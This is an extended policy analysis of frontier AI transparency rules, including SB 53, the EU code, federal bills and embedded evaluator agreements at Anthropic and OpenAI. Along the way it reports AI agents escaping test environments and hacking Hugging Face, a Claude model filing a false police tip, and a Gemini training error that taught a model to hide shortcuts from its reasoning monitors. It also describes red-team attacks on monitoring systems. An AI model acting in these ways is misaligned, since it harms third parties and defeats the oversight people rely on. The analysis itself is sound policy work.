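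By the time it releases the model, Larkfield must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. Larkfield may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

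The law doesn't define how much risk is too much, so Larkfield sets its own limits. The law also lets Larkfield publish the results on the day of release, so the state may not see them before customers do.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Larkfield's engineers already use the new model, so the office might receive one of these summaries before the release.

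Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

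If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The office may pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them under California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals.

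Employees are another source of information. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports a problem.

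SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Suppose a Larkfield salesperson learns that the company has hidden a test result. She can still report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule doesn't cover her.

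The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks makes their published promises legally enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break.

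SB 53 gives California information it can use to fine companies, issue warnings, prepare for emergencies and write better laws, but it does not give the state power to delay a release, order a test or shut down a model.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027. Illinois has since enacted SB 315. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary 2025 code of practice describes how they can comply. The code's chapter on safety and security covers severe risks. The table compares these rules with California's.

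| Rules | Content | Recipient | Timing | Power that the information feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and release report; internal-use summaries; critical incidents | Public for the framework and release report; emergency office for the rest | Release report by release; summaries quarterly; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
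| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; developer's statement; safety incidents | Public for the framework; an office in the state's financial regulator for the rest | Statement before operating and every two years; incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework; incidents | Public and state authorities | Continuing duty for the framework; reports after incidents | Holding developers to their safety commitments |
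| EU code, safety chapter | Safety framework; report on each model; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries where needed | Model report normally by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The last column shows the largest difference between the EU rules and the state laws. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The AI Office also receives a full report on each model, while California receives the same summaries as the public. But a report that arrives on the day of release leaves regulators little time to prevent harm.

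American companies may treat the state laws as national ones. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Patrick McLaughlin, an economist interviewed for the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), is more worried about differences between states, which he compares to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. Three fairly similar laws are not yet a great burden, but their details could still diverge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation.

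### Incidents that nobody had to report

The definition of an incident mattered within SB 53's first year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, lists other organizations that disclosed serious containment failures around the same time, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

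California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the statute, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage meets that threshold only if the model also deceived its developer to get around controls and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

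The public learned of the break-in because OpenAI announced it, and a less open company could lawfully have kept quiet about a similar one. Such cases are among the most useful evidence for new rules because they show, before anyone dies, how safeguards fail. Kolt and colleagues included near misses in their scheme for this reason.

A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, and the emergency office would have to find the serious ones among them. The state could ask for urgent notice of real break-ins and a periodic summary of minor cases.

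There is little other public evidence from the first year. The state's first annual report on incidents is not due until 2027, so nobody outside the government can yet tell how many reports California received, if any. Still, several of the parties most familiar with the law want it strengthened. In August 2026, OpenAI said that lawmakers should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the state government recommended broader incident reporting, citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

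A smaller case shows why the deadline and the recipient matter. In July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

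Detectives with a false lead in a murder case need to learn that it is false within hours, before they question an innocent person. A notice to California's emergency office would not have reached them, and a public report in October would have come too late. SB 53 did not require any notice, because a false tip that injures nobody falls well below its threshold. A better rule would give developers a deadline of hours or days to notify both a regulator and the organisation that the model acted on.

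Even a short deadline can still allow long delays if it starts when the company discovers the problem, as California's 15-day deadline does. A company that doesn't check its agents' records for two months could report on time and still leave the police with a false lead for those months. The law would also have to require developers to check regularly what their agents have done online.

### Is it enough to inform the government?

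Anthropic argued for a law much like SB 53 less than three months before Newsom signed it. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. It also proposed making it illegal to lie about compliance, which would give employees a clear violation to report under existing whistleblower laws.

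The company's main argument is that the law can require disclosure now, whereas experts may need years to agree on safety standards, and testing methods go out of date within months. A law that prescribed particular tests could soon require the wrong ones, but developers can publish their current methods and improve them later. Mandatory disclosure would also give lawmakers evidence on whether to regulate further and keep companies from ending disclosures they had been making voluntarily.

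Anthropic had an interest in this proposal. It pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had such frameworks, so the law would have required little new from the leading companies. But the law would have required them to keep following these practices and less careful competitors to do the same.

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank with less at stake, reached a similar conclusion when he compared the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

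*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. The law lets companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims. The report takes its title from the approach that California's working group recommended.

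The Carnegie report does not treat SB 53 as sufficient. It says California will need stronger outside evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. It leaves important choices open, such as how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Its writers know the law's setting well. One has since joined California's emergency office and another has joined Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI.

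The law also provides limited means of checking companies. It bans materially false statements and protects some employees who expose them, but it doesn't let the emergency office test a model or inspect a company's records. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers amended the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped mandatory independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

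The opposition dated back to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after that dispute, state lawmakers turned towards transparency and put less emphasis on liability. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

Critics object that a government can learn from these reports that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop it. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that private assessors may one day do much of the checking, but says the government must always keep "the authority to act when the private layer fails".

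California's government now largely agrees. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the reporting scheme with Kolt, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations. SB 53 still applies as written, since these are only recommendations.

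Anthropic's argument about timing is a good reason to keep specific tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to deny the state emergency powers, because officials can base a shutdown decision on the best evidence available at the time. The harder problem is that officials might use these powers arbitrarily. A law can reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal, none of which depends on a particular test.

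### Federal bills that attach power to information

Three major proposals in Congress would let the federal government act on what it learns, though none was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

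- The **FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

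These powers change what companies have a reason to disclose. If a model can't go on sale without approval, a developer that withholds a test result delays its own product. Where the regulator has to justify blocking a model, a lack of evidence favours release. In the worked example, delay was the better choice without a test result because the chance of danger was 10%. With a 2% chance, the expected loss would be 4.9 from waiting and 2 from releasing. A rule that keeps every model off the market until someone proves it safe can therefore do more harm than good when most models are safe.

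A power to block models also works poorly without some idea of what counts as dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have no binding standard for judging Larkfield's seven networks, so the company could not easily predict the decision. A binding standard would make decisions more predictable but could go out of date, as Anthropic fears. Lawmakers could specify the type of harm in the statute and let the regulator update the tests.

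The SAFE AI Act relies less on reporting forms than the other two. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems that no reporting template covers, and a company that must pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to prevent them even if no regulator reads about them. Liability helps victims only if they can find out whose model caused the harm, so incident notices are more important when companies are liable.

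One weaker alternative, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. Notifying Congress would help it write laws, but would not by itself inform a police department about a false tip.

Opponents of licensing say the government can learn enough through cooperation. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner notes that most frontier developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate their models before launch. Such cooperation is quick to arrange and avoids delaying safe models, but a company can end it when the results become inconvenient. The president could also veto any stronger bill. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible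 Approach*, sees this as an opportunity for lighter rules.

### A government review that the public cannot see

The federal government already reviews some models before release, under an arrangement that no statute sets out. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for access to models up to 30 days before release. The order states it creates no mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

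*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that while officials were working on the framework, an export-control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations received early access to models, but the government published no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The government now has early access to models and a practical ability to hold them back, which is much of what critics of SB 53 want it to have, but the public can't see how it uses either.

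There are good reasons to keep part of this secret. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train models to pass them without making the models safer. A published list of what a model can attack would help attackers. Companies may also share more when they trust officials to protect their trade secrets. De Mooy criticizes the framework but accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle and that the government should classify some technical details.

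She objects that the secrecy goes much further than this. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can find out which models the review covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how a company can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell whether officials held back a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company. Ball and Kokotajlo had warned of a similar imbalance.

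For decades, the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which export controls applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would take the same middle course for AI by publishing the types of capability that trigger a review. She acknowledges that developers can stay just below a simple compute threshold, so she would use it only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous abilities. Reviews would have a time limit, after which the model would go on sale unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

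She would also have the government publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and promptly announce any restriction it places on a model. Neither disclosure would reveal test questions. In rare cases, an announcement might alert attackers to a weakness that defenders hadn't yet repaired, which would justify a short delay.

The case for secrecy is convincing for the tests and the detailed findings, but not for the criteria, the time limits or the outcomes, which people outside government need for their own decisions. A hospital that relies on one developer's model needs to know whether officials could switch it off without warning, so that it can arrange a substitute. Companies can also advertise that their models completed the government's review, but under the present framework a hospital that reads this claim can't find out what the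 review covered or whether officials attached any conditions.

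## Access for researchers and independent evaluators

Researchers decide what to study and whether others' results hold. Evaluators also decide whether to vouch for a company's claims. A summary helps little with these decisions because it gives the company's conclusion without the material that could disprove it.

The university group that doubts Larkfield's nine-day test already knows that the model took control of seven of twenty networks. To learn whether a longer test would give a worse result, the group needs the networks, the records of each attempt, and the model with and without its safeguards. It also needs the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform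 a stronger one. If the group repeated the test with a worse harness, it might wrongly conclude that Larkfield had overstated the danger.

An accurate summary can also mislead. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but concludes that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

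### Levels of access

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but only by studying its responses with its safeguards on. Other kinds of access let testers answer other questions.

| Access | What testers can examine | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | Answers from the released model | Whether it gives dangerous help with its safeguards on |
| Downloaded weights | The model's internal workings, and its behaviour after more training | Whether someone could remove its safeguards |
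| Special access through an API | Unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, written reasoning | What the model could do if its safeguards failed |
| Confidential documents | Full risk reports and test methods | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion |
| Work inside the company | Training runs, monitoring systems, staff | Whether the company takes the precautions it describes |

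Even researchers who download a model's weights cannot learn from them how the developer monitors the model. Those who study copying or bias may also need the training data, which none of these levels of access guarantees.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

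METR has also sent people inside companies for short exercises. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises. Nobody could have found them by questioning a public chatbot, because the monitoring systems are not part of it.

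Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need to work inside AI companies. It says that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, as on the model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR therefore assessed companies instead of single models. It examined whether AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to run without anyone's knowledge or permission.

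### Testing without an invitation

A developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose lenient ones, so uninvited testers are a useful check. But someone who tries thousands of phrasings to get past a model's safeguards looks just like an attacker, and developers' terms of use often forbid such attempts. The developer can close the tester's account or threaten to sue.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research on security flaws. Companies can still sue these researchers, and testing a model's answers for racial bias may not count as security research.

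*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules on reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Because attackers would also call themselves researchers, the paper proposes letting universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either measure would protect tests of released models without letting anyone see an internal model or a training run.

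### When silence gives a company away

Outside checks also affect what companies choose to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if buyers can check a seller's claims, sellers may reveal almost everything without a law requiring it. Economists call this "unravelling".

Suppose five developers sell similar models, and their safeguards block 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attacks in a standard test. Hospitals know these five figures but not which figure belongs to which developer. They pay each developer in proportion to the figure they expect it to have.

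If no developer publishes a result, hospitals expect 50% from each of them. The safest developer gains by publishing its result of 90%. Hospitals then know that the other four average 40%, so the developer at 70% gains by publishing too.

| Developers still silent | What hospitals expect from them | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 50% | The developer at 90% |
| 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% | 40% | The developer at 70% |
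| 50%, 30%, 10% | 30% | The developer at 50% |
| 30%, 10% | 20% | The developer at 30% |
| 10% | 10% | Nobody |

In the end only the worst developer withholds its result, and hospitals can infer as much from that as they would learn from a published result. This argument depends on five conditions, and AI developers don't fully meet any of them.

- **Buyers can check the claims.** Otherwise the developer at 10% can claim 90% too, and hospitals have no reason to believe anyone. Most claims about AI safety tests are hard or impossible for outsiders to check.
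- **Publishing costs little.** Developers risk lawsuits and may reveal secrets to rivals or attackers. If publishing costs a developer as much as it would lose from a 15-point fall in its figure, the developer at 30% stays silent, because it would gain only 10 points. At a cost of 25 points, the developer at 50% stays silent as well.
- **Buyers know that the developer has a result.** Suppose each developer is only 50% likely to have run the test, whatever the quality of its safeguards. Silence may then mean that there is no result, so hospitals expect about 41% from a silent developer. Developers that scored 30% or 10% can hide among those that never ran the test.
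- **Everyone agrees on what counts as good news.** Larkfield's seven networks out of twenty would alarm a regulator but might attract a security firm that wants a model to attack its clients' networks and find their weaknesses.
- **Buyers notice silence and assume the worst.** In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found that people were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld a checkable number. Chatbot users may be even less suspicious, since many have never heard of the documents where a number would appear.

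Because of the costs, a careful developer with valuable secrets may publish less than a careless one with nothing to protect.

Evaluators can help with several of these conditions, though they cannot make customers take notice. They can confirm a claim without publishing the secrets behind it, and tell the public that a result exists even if the company withholds it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's specific safety claims.

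### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four agreements.

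| Arrangement | Scope | What the company can redact | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, on whether models try to subvert controls and whether OpenAI would notice | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
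| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Confidential information | Its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Confidential information | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

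The two companies' arrangements differ most in scope. METR's team at Anthropic has broad access, while each assessor at OpenAI has a set topic and the resources OpenAI agrees to provide for it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire can still make OpenAI's models safer, but such work does not amount to an independent assessment of the company.

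OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A long delay would make a report useless for deciding whether to release the model. At Anthropic, METR published its first major assessment a week after finishing the work.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Outsiders can test a released model, but they depend on evaluators such as Transluce to learn anything about one that never leaves the company. However, OpenAI must let the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of its controlling foundation's board, so the committee's members have the facts they need to challenge management.

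The new agreements give evaluators more freedom to describe the limits on their work than METR's June agreement did. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right "meta-transparency". OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. These terms address part of the unravelling problem, because readers at least know when a company has withheld something important.

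### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much a company can still withhold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR was not paid, but it used Anthropic's models for free in its analysis.

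METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

An evaluator who has read the full text can at least judge whether the redactions are fair. In a March 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR examined five redactions. For each, it checked Anthropic's stated reason, whether the company had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR accepted the label "intellectual property protection" on four of the five, although one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. Such a review helps only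 readers who trust METR.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that people should not trust the arrangement. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for regulators who can order a bank to change what it does.

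METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-run research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its August review. This willingness to disagree eases some of the concern about bias, but it doesn't address METR's lack of power.

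Payment raises a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Government funding would help most if the company also could no longer end an evaluator's access.

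### What employees can tell an evaluator

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

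The three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak, who said that talking to METR was the job, reported being told that the problem was how this was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Whoever is right, the dispute affects evaluators, because employees who don't know what they may say will say less. Interviews are an important source because documents often omit the reason for a decision or the doubts people raised about it.

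Under the agreement that Apollo signed five weeks later, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This stops an employee's mistake from being published as fact. It also lets OpenAI withhold an awkward fact that only employees know, although Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

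Employees would have more protection if each agreement listed in advance the subjects they may discuss and ruled out punishment for discussing them. California's new whistleblower rules do not cover what employees tell a private evaluator such as METR.

### Promises that change without notice

To check whether a company keeps its promises, an evaluator needs to know what it promised, and that is already hard to establish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to judge whether a company had kept them. The researchers also warned that without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

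*Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) measured how often companies leave changes to their frameworks out of their own accounts of the revisions. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with any changelog or announcement, and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The pairs contained 710 instances of commitments. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its strength, or what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

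Companies had published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. For each material change in those eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| What the company's account contained | Material changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its general type, but not what happened to it | 134 | 34% |
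| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

The rate of silence is 64% on a strict reading, which counts the last two rows as silent; a lenient reading counts only the last row. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where an account existed, companies were silent about 70% of these changes and 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

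OpenAI's earlier framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause about outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the company's changelog covered this change. An evaluator who read only the newer version would not know about the earlier, firmer promise.

The 64% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that all five of its material changes were marked. But Anthropic did not mark up its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes, 58 of which were silent on the strict reading.

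Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled disputes, and language models did the other coding. No second person coded the changes independently. The codings differed most on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. On a sample of fifty changes and commitments, coding by two other models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the broad result held. The study does not compare its results with other industries or show that any company meant to hide anything.

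Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to their frameworks and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. A general description satisfies both California's duty to justify changes and the EU code's requirement for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A full list would save each evaluator from repeating the comparison, and it would reveal no trade secrets, since the old and new versions are normally both public. It would help less with commitments so vague that nobody can tell whether a new wording is weaker.

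### A training mistake that others can use

Companies sometimes disclose an error in enough detail for others to act on it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally also penalised the reasoning that the model wrote before answering.

Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the first figure might think the model had become more honest. The model had learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, which people and monitoring software read to catch misbehaviour. Google gave this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

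Another developer can use this account to look for the same error in its own training runs. An evaluator working inside a company can ask for records showing whether any penalty applied to the model's reasoning and, if one did, place less trust in monitors that read that reasoning. A university group can repeat the mistake deliberately on a small open model to see how strong the penalty must be before the effect appears. This would be useful because Google described only one run, and the size of the effect may depend on the model and the tasks.

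## Information for companies that build on a model

Suppose the software firm's hospital product, built on Larkfield's model, leaves an allergy out of its summary of a patient's record. The patient will complain to the hospital, and the hospital will complain to the firm, which cannot repair the model. The firm may recover little from Larkfield if the terms of service limit Larkfield's liability.

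A company in this position has to make several decisions about a model that it knows only from outside.

| Decision | Facts that could change it |
|---|---|
| Which model to choose | Error rates on similar work, price, speed, and where customers' data goes |
| Which uses to allow | Tasks that the model does badly, and uses that the developer forbids |
| What to test | Known weaknesses, and what the developer has already tested |
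| Whether to switch after an update | What changed, and how long the old version will remain available |

A company has to make the last decision again with every new version. An update that improves a model at most tasks can make it worse at one, and a company that learns of the update from customer complaints has missed the chance to test it first.

### What the AI Act requires developers to provide

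Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on those models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026, and the July 2026 amendments to the Act left this duty unchanged. The duty covers companies that "intend to integrate" a model, so a firm can ask for the documentation while it is still choosing a model. The documentation must give the firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to meet its own duties under the Act. Developers may still protect trade secrets.

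The duty does not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the Act classes the model as posing systemic risk. A hospital that runs a small open model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building may therefore get less documentation, but it can test the model as much as it likes.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists eleven items as the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters (the values the model learns in training), the largest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. None is a test result or an error rate, so a developer can cover the whole list without revealing how often its model is wrong.

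A firm could reasonably argue that nobody has a "good understanding" of a model's limitations without knowing its error rates, but a small firm would have to make that argument against a large supplier. The Commission could add error rates to the annex without proposing a new law, because it has the power to amend the annex in response to technological developments.

### Who gets each item on the form

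The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a template for this documentation, the *Model Documentation Form*, which marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Developers should give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request. The authorities get theirs only when the AI Office asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what the authorities strictly need. Regulators must therefore tie disclosure to a decision more strictly than downstream companies do.

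| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and instructions for integrating the model | No | No | Yes |
| Amount of computation used in training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
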